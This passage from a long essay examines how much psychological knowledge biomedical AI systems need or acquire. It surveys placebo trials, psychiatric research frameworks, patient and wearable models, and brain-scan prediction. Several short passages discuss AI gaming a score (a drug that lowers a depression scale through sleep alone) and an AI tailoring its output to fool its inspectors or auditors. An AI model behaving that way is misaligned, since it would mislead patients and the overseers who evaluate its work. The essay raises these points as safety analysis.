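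*Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* (Irving Kirsch and colleagues, 2008) pooled 35 trials of four newer antidepressants, with 5,133 patients, using data that companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. The trials used the Hamilton scale, on which an interviewer asks about symptoms such as low mood, guilt and sleep problems and turns the answers into a score of up to about 50. Scores fell by 9.6 points on the drugs and 7.8 on placebo, so the improvement on placebo was 81% as large as on the drugs. The difference of 1.8 points was 0.32 standard deviations. Andrea Cipriani and colleagues later pooled 522 trials of 21 antidepressants and found a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Psychiatrists still argue about how much a difference of that size helps a patient.

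Expectation can't account for all of the 7.8 points, because people tend to join a trial when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. Separating the two effects requires another group that gets no treatment, not even a placebo. In 2010, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche reviewed about 200 trials with such a group and found that placebos reduced reported pain by about 0.28 standard deviations, though the effect varied widely between trials.

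Placebos can apparently work even when patients know what they are. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues randomly assigned 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome to three weeks of openly labelled placebo pills or to no pills, with equal attention from staff. They told patients that the pills were inert but that placebos had helped in earlier studies. In the pill group, 59% reported adequate relief, compared with 35% in the other group, and the groups differed by about 0.8 standard deviations on the main scale of improvement. The trial was small and short, and the patients had answered an advertisement for a "mind-body" study, so they may have been unusually receptive. But in a later trial with 262 patients, open placebos also worked better than no pills, and they did about as well as disguised ones.

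A placebo arm lets a domain-restricted AI estimate a drug's effect without knowing how hope affects patients, because it only has to subtract one group's results from the other's. But the people who design the trial need to know this. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly 15.7 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.32 therefore requires about 153 patients per group. If enthusiastic recruiters and frequent friendly check-ups improve the placebo group's results until the difference is only 0.2, each group needs about 392. Side effects can also distort the comparison, because a patient with a dry mouth may guess that she is on the real drug.

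Then people have to take the medicine. The World Health Organization estimated in 2003 that only about half of patients with chronic illnesses in rich countries take their treatment as prescribed. Missed doses can keep an effective drug from working. In VOICE, a trial with more than 5,000 African women at risk of HIV, one group was assigned a daily tablet of two antiviral drugs. The women reported taking about 90% of their doses, but researchers detected the medicine in only 29% of the group's blood samples, and the tablets gave no measurable protection. The same tablets cut infections by 75% in Partners PrEP, a trial with couples in Kenya and Uganda, where most participants took them.

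A later drug, lenacapavir, got around the problem because an injection protects for six months. None of the 2,134 young women who received it in the PURPOSE 1 trial caught HIV. Somebody had to notice that women weren't taking the tablets, but a chemist, or an AI doing the chemist's work, could have made progress knowing only that a dose must last half a year.

### Addiction, depression and epidemics

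Pain research uses psychological measurements to test drugs, whereas some addiction research uses chemical tests to measure the effect of a psychological treatment. US regulators had approved no drug for cocaine addiction by 2025, and one of the better treatments is to reward people for abstaining. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave counselling to 40 cocaine users, and half of them also got vouchers for goods whenever a urine sample was free of cocaine. The vouchers grew in value with each consecutive clean sample. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24 weeks of treatment, against 40% of the others, and the average longest run without cocaine was 11.7 weeks, against 6.0. The vouchers steered patients' behaviour through reinforcement, which Skinner had studied, although the patients had agreed to this.

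Psychological symptoms, such as feeling worthless, are part of depression. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard treatment, has patients test such beliefs against events in their lives. An AI without psychological knowledge could contribute nothing to this therapy, though it could still look for drugs to treat depression.

Epidemic forecasters need psychology to make their predictions. If each case infects 2.5 others, 100 cases lead to about 9,800 new ones in the fifth round of infection. If people halve their contacts, the fifth round brings about 300. Virology alone can't predict whether they will. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January without further interventions or changes in behaviour. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases,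 partly because foreign aid arrived and families changed how they buried their dead. Fear can matter more than official orders. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone data to compare American businesses on either side of boundaries between different lockdown rules. Customer traffic had fallen by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of them.

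An epidemic model depends heavily on psychology, but it only predicts how groups behave, so it doesn't need to know much about any individual. However, a published forecast also changes what people do. A system that aimed to make its forecasts come true would have to anticipate how readers would react to them, which again raises the concern about an AI that can tailor its writing to its inspectors.

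### Psychiatry in measurable terms

If psychiatrists could describe mental illness as faults in brain circuits, a bodily AI might be able to treat it. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) has encouraged research in roughly this direction since 2009, through a framework called the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC). NIMH's *About RDoC* explains that psychiatrists diagnose by counting symptoms, and that two people can have the same diagnosis with few or no symptoms in common. Under RDoC, researchers set diagnoses aside and study functions that everybody has, across the whole range from healthy to ill. The framework groups these functions into six domains: responses to threat and loss, responses to reward, cognition, social life, arousal and sleep, and movement. Researchers measure each function in several ways, including genes, brain circuits, behaviour and self-report. In 2013, The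 Scientist's *NIMH to Steer Away from New Manual* reported that Thomas Insel, then NIMH's director, expected the project to "transform diagnosis".

*Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by NIMH staff, reports that RDoC's dedicated grants have produced more than a thousand papers. It also describes findings that cut across the old diagnostic categories. In one study, 28% of patients with schizophrenia, supposedly a disorder of severe cognitive impairment, did no worse on cognitive tests than healthy people, while 46% of patients with psychotic bipolar disorder had moderate or severe impairments. In another, researchers recorded anxious patients' heart rates and startle responses while the patients imagined their own worst fears. The patients whose bodies reacted least were the most impaired in daily life.

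*Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development* (Magaraggia, Di Cesare and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators have yet to approve any treatment developed explicitly on Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) principles. For *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) used an AI model to sort the abstracts of 8,897 grants. Grants that cut across diagnoses became steadily more common and produced about 2.4 more papers each than other grants, but their odds of leading to a patent were 63% lower. Grants about social processes had the lowest odds, about a ninth of those for other grants. Patents are a crude measure, but the pattern is consistent with research becoming harder to turn into products as it gets closer to how people deal with one another.

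Aticaprant, which blocks a type of opioid receptor, came closest. Researchers tested it for anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, in patients with various mood and anxiety disorders. After eight weeks, the drug had increased activity in a reward region of the brain, and patients taking it reported more pleasure than those on placebo. A second trial, in depressed patients, supported the result. But the final trials once again enrolled patients with a conventional diagnosis of depression and used a general depression scale, and the company halted one in March 2025 because the drug wasn't working well enough. Magaraggia and colleagues think the change of patients and scale may have lost the effect. That is possible, but navacaprant, which targets the same receptor, failed in a late trial that included a pleasure questionnaire among its main secondary measures.

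In *What kind of science for psychiatry?*, Kirmayer and Crafa (2014) accept RDoC as a scheme for neurobiology but call it "impoverished and conceptually flawed" as a general account of mental disorder. They argue that disorders depend on what things mean to people and on their social surroundings, so no list of circuits could fully account for them. The psychologist Howard Berenbaum made a similar objection: "One cannot study in rats the belief that one is worthless." The leading psychiatrists Pickersgill interviewed for *Psychiatry and the Sociology of Novelty* (2019) also found RDoC too reliant on neurobiology and too remote from the clinic.

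Morris and colleagues quote that line themselves. They reply that RDoC never confined researchers to what humans share with rats, that it gives no kind of measurement priority over the others, and that it was always meant to guide research, not to replace diagnosis. This defence is reasonable, though more modest than Insel's talk of transformation. It also answers the charge of reductionism by pointing to the psychology RDoC has kept, which concedes that the research needs psychology as well as biology. That matters for a bodily AI. *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?* notes that five of RDoC's seven kinds of measurement are biological. The other two are behaviour and self-report, and without them nobody could tell that a difference in a brain circuit had anything to do with misery.

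### Could people do the psychological part?

People and AI could divide the work, though this would suit some tasks better than others. People would choose the illness, decide what counts as getting better and run the trials, while the AI designed the molecules. Companies already sell AI for the molecular work. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a model for biology and drug discovery.

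| Task | Psychological knowledge it needs | What people would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | None | Choose the protein |
| Cancer drug target | Hardly any | Decide which side effects are worth bearing |
| Painkiller | Enough to measure the result | Collect pain ratings |
| Trial with a placebo arm | Enough to manage expectation and adherence | Design and run the trial |
| Depression or addiction | Part of the illness or the treatment | Define recovery, and give any talking or voucher therapy |
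| Epidemic with changing behaviour | Part of the prediction | Forecast how people will react |

Brexanolone, a drug for postnatal depression, is a good test case because its biology is fairly clear. The body makes a hormone called allopregnanolone, which strengthens the calming effect of GABA. The hormone's level rises during pregnancy and falls sharply after the birth. Brexanolone is the same molecule, given through a drip. Once somebody had suggested that this fall might cause depression, an AI could have worked on the receptor, the dose and the formulation without any concept of sadness. But people would have had to make that suggestion, because it depends on knowing when mothers become depressed.

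They would also have had to choose the endpoint, the result used to judge the drug. Samantha Meltzer-Brody and colleagues (2018) used the Hamilton score 60 hours after the infusion began. Among the most severely depressed women, scores fell by 19.5 points on a lower dose, 17.7 on a higher dose and 14.0 on placebo. In a second trial, with moderately depressed women, they fell by 14.6 on the drug and 12.1 on placebo. The drug worked, but most of the improvement also occurred on placebo, and only the human partners would have known to plan for that.

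An AI told only to lower a patient's score on the Hamilton scale could do well by designing a sleeping pill. Three of the scale's 17 items concern sleep, and together they are worth up to 6 points, more than three times the average advantage of an antidepressant over placebo. A psychiatrist would see that a patient can sleep soundly and still feel hopeless, but a system with no concept of hopelessness would have no way to recognize the problem. Kumar and Garrabrant's warning about incomplete specifications applies here, so people would have to check every candidate drug for ways it might lower the score without helping the patient.

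The FDA approved brexanolone in 2019. Patients had to spend 60 hours on a drip under supervision because they could suddenly lose consciousness, and they could not be left alone with their babies. The manufacturer stopped selling it, and the FDA withdrew its approval in 2025. By then a related drug, zuranolone, was available as a pill. Here too, people could have named the obstacle, and the rest would have been a chemistry problem.

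So the division mostly works for brexanolone, provided that people tell the AI enough about the results, but it is hard to decide how much to tell it. If they test 20 molecules and report only whether each one worked, the AI gets at most 20 bits of information, which is far too little to build a useful model of people but also a poor guide to designing the next molecule. Every patient's answer to every question at every visit would help much more with that design work, but would also teach the AI a good deal about how people feel and how they describe it.

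People aren't very good at their half of the work. OpenAI cites a 7.9% approval rate for drugs that enter first-stage human trials, and identifies trials as the real bottleneck. By mid-2025, no drug discovered or designed by an AI had got through the final stage. In psychiatry, researchers cannot agree whether the drug aticaprant failed because of the molecule, the patients or the questionnaire. Supplying molecules faster in that field might mostly lengthen the queue for trials.

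### What medicine would give up

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses that AI could help cure or prevent most mental illness within five to ten years of becoming powerful enough. He runs the AI company Anthropic and used to build probes for studying neurons, though he says he is no expert in psychiatric disease. He sees four ways to make this progress: drugs and genetics, tools for measuring and altering neural activity, computational models of the brain, and behavioural treatment. A domain-restricted AI could work on drugs, and perhaps on the brain if its builders allowed it to learn that much, but it could not work on behavioural treatment. Amodei's example of such treatment is an "AI coach" that studies how a person deals with others and helps her to do better. This coach would need the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out.

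The illnesses at stake are a substantial part of medicine. The latest estimate comes from the Global Burden of Disease Study, an international project that measures illness in healthy years of life lost. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026) reports 1.17 billion cases in 2023. Mental disorders accounted for 6.1% of all healthy years lost to illness and early death, making them the fifth largest cause, up from twelfth in 1990. They were the largest cause of years lived with disability, at 17.3%. The study covers 12 disorders, which do not include addiction, though it is on Amodei's list.

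A domain-restricted AI would not lose all of that, because drugs and brain research have already helped. The Carney Institute (2024), a brain science centre at Brown University, describes a review in the journal *Cell* that credits neuroscience with antipsychotics, antidepressants and brain stimulation for depression. But the history of antidepressants is somewhat less encouraging for an AI that knows only bodies. Iproniazid, one of the first, was originally a tuberculosis treatment. In 1952 doctors in New York noticed that some of their patients on it had become remarkably cheerful, in a few cases before their lungs improved. An AI that tracked only the patients' lungs would have missed the drug's effect on mood.

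## What do today's biomedical AI systems learn about people?

What a biomedical AI system could have learned about people depends mainly on its training data. By that measure, existing systems fall into three groups: those trained only on molecular data, those trained on patient records, and general language models that were trained on a large share of everything people have written and later applied to biology.

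### Models of molecules

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, presented a later version of DeepMind's protein program. Given the molecules in a complex, it predicts the position of every atom. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* explains that the complex can include DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs, as well as proteins. The program learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures measured in laboratories. In training, it started from scrambled atom positions and learned to move each atom back towards its measured place.

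This training corrects only misplaced atoms. Knowing that a chemist was tired or a patient hopeful would never reduce such errors, so training doesn't push the program to represent either person, and the archive contains no examples to learn from. AlphaFold 3 also seems to stay fairly close to its data. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* compared test cases with the program's training set, the archive's contents up to September 2021. AlphaFold 3 predicted how an antibody binds its target more accurately when that set included a similar pair.

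Other models in this family differ mainly in what they predict. ESM3, from the start-up EvolutionaryScale, learned by filling in hidden parts of about 2.8 billion natural proteins. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its training data came from species across the tree of life. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene is in a given tissue.

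Nothing in AlphaGenome's training data links a sequence to anything that anyone thought or did, although genes affect temperament and some of the measurements came from the brains of human donors. Biomedical training data reflect human interests only faintly. Biologists have measured far more structures for proteins involved in disease than for obscure ones, and people chose the keywords that describe protein functions in ESM3's data. These choices reveal little more than what biologists have found worth studying, and it is hard to see how a system could use that to fool an inspector.

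Doctors can even use these models when working on conditions that affect the mind. *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* reviews tools for interpreting the genetic variants behind such disorders. One of them is ESMFold, an older relative of ESM3 that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Its input is only the protein sequence and includes nothing about the learning difficulties that the doctor knows the patient has.

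### Models of patients

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, treated a medical history as text in which each "word" is a diagnosis and the patient's age when first diagnosed. They adapted GPT-2, an early language model, and trained it on the histories of 402,799 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their model, Delphi-2M, predicts a person's next diagnosis and the time until it occurs.

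It does this by giving every disease a rate. The chance that a particular disease comes next is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, and the average wait for the next diagnosis is one divided by that sum. Suppose a woman's rate for depression is 0.02 a year and her rates for all other diseases add up to 0.18. Then the average wait for her next diagnosis is five years, and the chance that it will be depression is 10%.

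The diagnoses the model learns to predict include mental illnesses. They come from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which has a chapter on mental and behavioural disorders. Shmatko and colleagues gave the model data on smoking, drinking and body weight but deliberately did not train it to predict them. It still learns to predict disorders due to tobacco and alcohol, which have codes in the mental disorders chapter. Deliberate self-harm is missing because ICD-10 puts it in a later chapter on external causes, which the study left out. A similar model that Zhichao Yang and colleagues trained on American health records in 2023 does predict self-harm.

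Researchers usually score such models by AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random person who gets the diagnosis than to a random person who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Delphi-2M averages about 0.76 across diseases, or 0.70 when predicting ten years ahead. It scored 0.67 on Danish records without retraining. When Shmatko and colleagues used it to simulate people's futures from the age of 60, about 17% of the diagnoses it produced for the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% for predictions from age and sex alone. The model therefore captures some differences between individuals, but it does not predict most of what happens to them.

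In the model, a psychiatric diagnosis raises the predicted rates of other psychiatric diagnoses. These links are still visible after ten years, by which time those among complications of pregnancy have vanished. The model learned to group the codes for depression and anxiety from data on people who had both, without being given the grouping.

Delphi-2M also learned how hospitals and GP practices keep records. It predicts blood poisoning at eight times the rate for people who have other hospital data as for people who have none, partly because the study had no hospital records for some participants. A diagnosis enters a record only after somebody has felt ill, decided to see a doctor and described the problem, so a model trained on diagnoses also learns, to some extent, who seeks help.

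Watches record daily life much more directly. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, which Google trained to fill in missing stretches of signal from five million people's devices. Doing this well requires learning some of people's routines and physical responses, such as when they sleep and how their heart rate changes on the stairs. In *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025), Apple trained a model called WBM to give similar summaries to two weeks from the same person's life and different summaries to weeks from different people. This rewards the model for learning whatever distinguishes one person from another.

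In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to overnight recordings from sleep laboratories. Their model, SleepFM, learns to match brain waves, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing from the same stretch of sleep. They then tested how well its summaries of these recordings predicted later diagnoses.

| Model | Training data | Training target | Results on mind or behaviour |
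|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-2M | Diagnoses of 402,799 people | Next diagnosis and its timing | Psychiatric diagnoses stay linked after ten years |
| SensorFM | Signals from 5 million people's watches | Missing stretches of signal | Beat hand-designed measures on at least 7 of 8 mental health tasks |
| WBM | Activity and vital signs of about 162,000 people | Telling one person's weeks from another's | Explained 59% of the variation in sleep duration |
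| SleepFM | 585,000 hours of sleep from about 65,000 people | Matching signals from the same moment | AUC of 0.74 for mental disorders |

SleepFM's 0.74 is an average over 58 conditions. A simpler model that used only age, sex, weight and race scored 0.66, so data from a night of sleep improves the predictions modestly. Brain signals contributed most to the predictions of mental disorders. Cleveland Clinic's *AI Model Stratifies Sleep-Based Risk and Clinical Outcomes* (2026) describes a newer sleep model that focuses on heart disease, neurological disease and survival.

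Other results for wearables are similarly modest. In *Longitudinal wearable monitoring and polygenic risk for incident major depressive disorder* (2026), a statistical model ranked people by their risk of new depression. Using age, sex, habits and genetic risk, it scored 0.650 on a measure much like AUC. Adding wearable data raised the score to 0.703. StepFM, a model of step counts in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction* (2026), scored 0.89 for worsening disability in people with multiple sclerosis but only 0.66 for severe fatigue. *An Explainable Anomaly Detection Framework for Monitoring Depression and Anxiety* (2025) reports that earlier studies of these conditions varied widely in how well they predicted them, and warns that models from small datasets may not work for new people. Narayanswamy and colleagues also caution against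 treating a model of a population as a forecast for an individual.

### Personal facts that nobody labelled

These models learn some things about people that their training data doesn't state. Age and sex are the usual examples. Simple programs can use SleepFM's summaries to tell men from women with an AUC of 0.86 and to estimate age to within about seven years. WBM's summaries predict sex almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, though Erturk and colleagues acknowledge that this information may have leaked in, because Apple's formulas for some of the input measurements already use the wearer's age and sex. Adding age, sex and similar facts to the inputs helped SensorFM less than it helped smaller models. SensorFM's developers suggest that the model had "implicitly learned" those traits through training at that scale.

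Researchers got their first big surprise of this kind from medical images. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from about 284,000 patients. It identified a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, which eye doctors had not known was possible, and identified smokers with an AUC of 0.71. In 2021, Edward Korot and colleagues replicated the result for sex with UK Biobank photographs. Their network was right 87% of the time on that collection and 79% on patients from a London eye hospital. Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues had meanwhile traced part of the difference to anatomy. They showed that ordinary measurements, such as the angles of blood vessels and the colour around the optic nerve, also distinguish the sexes, though less well.

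The networks' ability to predict race was harder to explain. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believed to be impossible. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 from chest X-rays and 0.81 from mammograms. The team then tested possible explanations and mostly ruled them out. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build together reached about 0.65. Removing the information about bone density made little difference. The networks usually did nearly as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, and some signal remained in images of four by four pixels.

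Later work has partly explained the result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reported that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, even at other hospitals, but did much worse on race. What success they had with race seemed to come from characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups in the data. In 2024, William Lotter showed that the way technicians take and process chest X-rays accounts for part of the race signal in those images. Even on chest X-rays, an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues had reached only 0.66 for race, though with just 1,296 images. The X-ray finding is probably real, but at least some of it comes from how hospitals take X-rays, and it does not extend to every kind of scan.

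In all these image studies, researchers supplied the answers during training. The results show that the information is in the pictures, not that every system trained on them will learn it. But Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks trained only to detect disease also encoded race, sex and age, and that networks which encoded them more strongly tended to have error rates that differed more between groups.

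### A narrow job for a general model

Shmatko and colleagues compared Delphi-2M with Llama 3.1, a general language model from Meta, by giving Llama much the same task. They told it to "Pretend you are a healthcare risk assessment tool", gave it an example and asked it not to object. Delphi-2M has 2.2 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned, and a vocabulary of 1,270 items, nearly all of them diagnoses. Llama had eight billion parameters and had been trained on trillions of words, many of them from the web. Both models only estimated risks in the test, but Llama could also have written a letter comforting the patient's wife.

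Using a language model for biomedical work limits what users ask of it but doesn't change what it learned in training. The model learns by predicting the next word in texts such as arguments, advertisements, love letters and complaints, and its predictions improve if it represents what the writer wants and how the reader will react. Developers who later adapt the model for biology add to this knowledge and rarely try to remove any of it, which is a separate and difficult task.

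Cell2Sentence-Scale, which Syed Rizvi and colleagues at Yale and Google released in 2025, has a very narrow job for a language model. It represents a cell as a "sentence" that lists the names of the cell's genes in order of activity. The largest version predicted that a drug called silmitasertib would make tumours easier for the immune system to recognise under certain conditions, and experiments on cells supported this. The developers trained the model on roughly a billion tokens (word fragments) of cell data and biological text. But they started from Google's Gemma 2, which had already trained on about 13,000 times as much text: 13 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific articles. The extra training may have weakened some of what Gemma had learned, but nobody set out to remove what it had learned about people.

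Google's AI co-scientist makes fuller use of the same kind of inheritance. Juraj Gottweis and colleagues described it in 2025 as a team of agents that all run on Google's general model, Gemini. A scientist states a goal in ordinary English, then some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. The system compares the hypotheses in pairs through simulated debates and uses the results to rank them, much as chess players are ranked. Some of its suggestions, including drugs for a form of leukaemia, have held up in laboratory tests on cells.

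Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits is a reason to look closely at those debates. They select hypotheses that a judge finds convincing, and the judge is itself a model trained on human writing. True hypotheses presumably tend to win, but so do well-argued ones. The method therefore has the same built-in problem as the transit designs that look good. The laboratory experiments at the end are a real safeguard, but they test only the few ideas that have already won.

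Developers have good reasons to build on general models, which can infer what a scientist's request leaves out. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, the 2026 model for drug discovery, also takes instructions in ordinary English, which no model could learn to do from genomes alone.

A general model has learned enough about people to be useful in a clinic. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated the severity of people's post-traumatic stress from what they said in interviews. The correlation between its estimates and their spending on mental healthcare about a year later was 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. The estimates explained only about 7% of the variation, but the quarter of people with the highest estimates accounted for about half of the total spending.

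Developers have also begun to combine the families. Google's engineers connected SensorFM to a health adviser that runs on Gemini 3 Flash, so that the sensor model estimates a person's condition and the language model writes to her about it. Four clinicians rated the adviser's summaries for 31 real people without knowing which version they were reading. They preferred the summaries that used SensorFM's predictions to those based only on basic personal details and daily figures from the watch, and found them about as good as summaries based on the true diagnoses and measurements. The combined system can estimate that someone is probably depressed and choose words to suit her.

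### Controlling knowledge by choosing the data

MIRI's imagined research centre would control what its AI knows by controlling what it trains on. This looks feasible for models of molecules. The Arc Institute tried it for another purpose when it left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data to make misuse harder. For a research assistant, engineers would have to select the data from the very start of training. Selecting only the biology for the last stage would be too late, because the model would already know about people.

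Knowledge of bodies and knowledge of minds are especially hard to separate in models of patients. If engineers deleted the chapter on mental disorders from Delphi-2M's training data, they would lose much of what the records contain about dementia, because ICD-10 puts some dementia codes in that chapter and others, including the one for Alzheimer's disease, among diseases of the nervous system. Yet they would keep alcoholic liver disease, which ICD-10 lists as a digestive disease, and from which a model could infer a good deal about how someone has lived. Narayanswamy and colleagues found similar overlaps inside SensorFM. Its predictions of insulin resistance, an early sign of diabetes, relied on some of the same internal features as its predictions of scores on a depression questionnaire. Removing those features to limit what the model knows about psychology might well make it less useful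 for diabetes.

Deleting a column of race labels hides even less when the data are images. Gichoya and colleagues cropped, blurred or filtered X-rays until a person could hardly make out a chest, and a model could often still detect race. This is a small real-life version of Yudkowsky's basement, the one thing in the house that a system was not supposed to know about. However, the image studies do not show that a system *needs* the forbidden fact to do its work, which was the harder part of his problem.

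These results also don't show that a system with access to personal traits understands anybody. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social and legal category and use patients' own descriptions of themselves, so strictly speaking, their network predicts a human behaviour, namely how a patient would fill in a form. But it contains nothing about why she would give that answer, what the question means to her or what might persuade her to leave it blank. Similarly, Delphi-2M can estimate the chance that a man will develop depression, but it has no representation of what he is depressed about, and Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating its associations as causes that someone could use to change his future. Of the four grades of behavioural handle, these models offer group prediction and a weak form of individual prediction. None of them was trained on what happens when somebody tries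 to influence a person.

Even weak predictions about a reviewer can spoil an audit. A model like WBM could estimate how long she had slept, and a better version of StepFM might detect that she was exhausted. But either would need data from her watch, which the builders could refuse to supply. They can't withhold data in this way from a language model, which can learn a lot about a reviewer from the comments she writes on its reports.

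## How well do brain scans, genes and body signals predict behaviour?

Data from brain scans, genes and wearable devices can predict average differences between groups much better than they can predict what one person will do, because errors about individuals largely cancel out in an average. Suppose a measurement has a correlation of 0.1 with test scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If researchers split ten thousand people into a high half and a low half on the measurement, the high half will almost certainly have the better average score. But someone using the measurement to guess whether a particular person scored above average will be right only about 53% of the time.

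### Brain scans

In a brain-wide association study, researchers look for brain features that vary between people along with a trait, such as intelligence or symptoms of depression. Participants usually lie still in an MRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In one common version, software divides the brain into 394 regions and calculates how closely activity in each pair of regions rises and falls together. This gives 77,421 measures of "functional connectivity" per person. The researchers then correlate each measure, across all participants, with scores on a test or questionnaire.

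For years the typical brain-imaging study had about 25 participants, and small studies often reported correlations above 0.2. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) checked such results using data from about 50,000 people in the ABCD Study of American children aged 9 and 10, the Human Connectome Project's study of young adults, and UK Biobank. Among the 3,928 children with the cleanest scans, the median correlation between a brain feature and a trait was 0.01. Only 1% of the correlations were above 0.06, and the largest that replicated in a second group of children was 0.16. Correlations with cognitive ability were similarly small in the two adult projects.

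The earlier studies had mostly found large correlations by chance. With 25 participants, the 99% confidence interval extends 0.52 either side of the correlation estimate, so two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same connection. A small study also needs a large correlation to reach statistical significance, and journals prefer significant results, so they tended to publish the overestimates. Marek and colleagues found that only about 5% of significant results replicated with fewer than 500 participants, and only 25% with nearly 2,000.

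Researchers can predict behaviour better with a multivariate model, which gives each brain feature a weight and combines them all into one prediction. Marek and colleagues' best multivariate model predicted crystallised intelligence (roughly, vocabulary and reading) with a correlation of 0.39 in children it had not been trained on. But averaged across methods and traits, the correlation was only 0.17 in new children, compared with 0.46 in the children used to build the models.

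Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that multivariate models avoid many of the problems of testing features one at a time. They may well be right that some of these results would replicate without thousands of participants. However, a correlation can replicate reliably and still be too weak to predict what one person will do.

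Better study design also helps. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, recommend choosing participants who differ widely on the trait and scanning them more than once. Choosing very different people makes a relationship easier to detect, but it doesn't make ordinary people more predictable. But when Marek and colleagues compared 86 measures of brain activity during tasks with 39 behavioural measures, the correlations were about as small as those from scans of people lying still.

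Another option is to scan people for longer. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, found that for scans of up to 20 minutes, accuracy rises with the logarithm of the total scanning time, so each doubling adds about the same amount. With 14-minute scans of 200 young adults, their model predicted a general cognitive ability score with a correlation of 0.33. Extending the scans to 58 minutes raised this to 0.40, while increasing the number of people to 700 instead raised it to 0.45. Adding people helps more because it improves the model's estimates of both the average person and how individuals differ from that average, whereas adding minutes improves only the second. Cognitive ability was the easiest trait to predict. Of the 59 traits and test results examined in the young adults, 30 never reached a correlation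 above 0.1.

Personality has been particularly difficult to predict. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* describes a failed attempt to reproduce earlier links between personality and brain connectivity. The paper doesn't rule out such links, but concludes that finding them reliably would probably take far more people than most studies have.

Large AI models trained on brain scans have so far been disappointing at predicting ability. Developers have hoped that they would find patterns that simpler methods miss. They learn mostly by filling in hidden parts of a scan, much as SensorFM does with data from watches. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them against a simple statistical model that used only functional connectivity. On the Human Connectome Project's young adults,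 the larger version of one model, BrainLM, had a correlation of 0.003 with cognitive ability, while the simple model reached 0.393 with the same scans. BrainLM's larger version also did worse than its smaller one.

Marraffini and colleagues blame the models' training target, which is to fill in missing parts of a scan. Heartbeats, breathing and head movements account for much of the signal, so a model can do this well by learning about them, and it may lose subtler patterns, such as three regions tending to be active together in a way that can't be seen from any pair of them. When the team used these three-way patterns to choose which combinations of regions to compare, a simple method reached 0.571, which they report as a record for this kind of data. They also retrained BrainLM to preserve the patterns, and it then did about as well as plain connectivity. This is good evidence that the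 training target was the problem, but the work is a preprint and covers only cognitive ability.

*Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps* (2025) reports a similar weakness in diagnosis. On four clinical datasets, large models struggled to beat plain connectivity reliably, though most beat it at identifying what kind of task people were doing or what kind of picture they were looking at. So a scan can give a fair idea of what is happening in someone's brain at the moment while predicting little about what sort of person they are.

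These results also reflect how crude the scans are. Each region contains millions of neurons, and a map of every neuron and connection might allow much better predictions. Measured connectivity also varies between scans of the same person. Marek and colleagues found correlations between repeated measurements of 0.79 in the Human Connectome Project, 0.48 in the ABCD Study and 0.39 in UK Biobank.

### Genes

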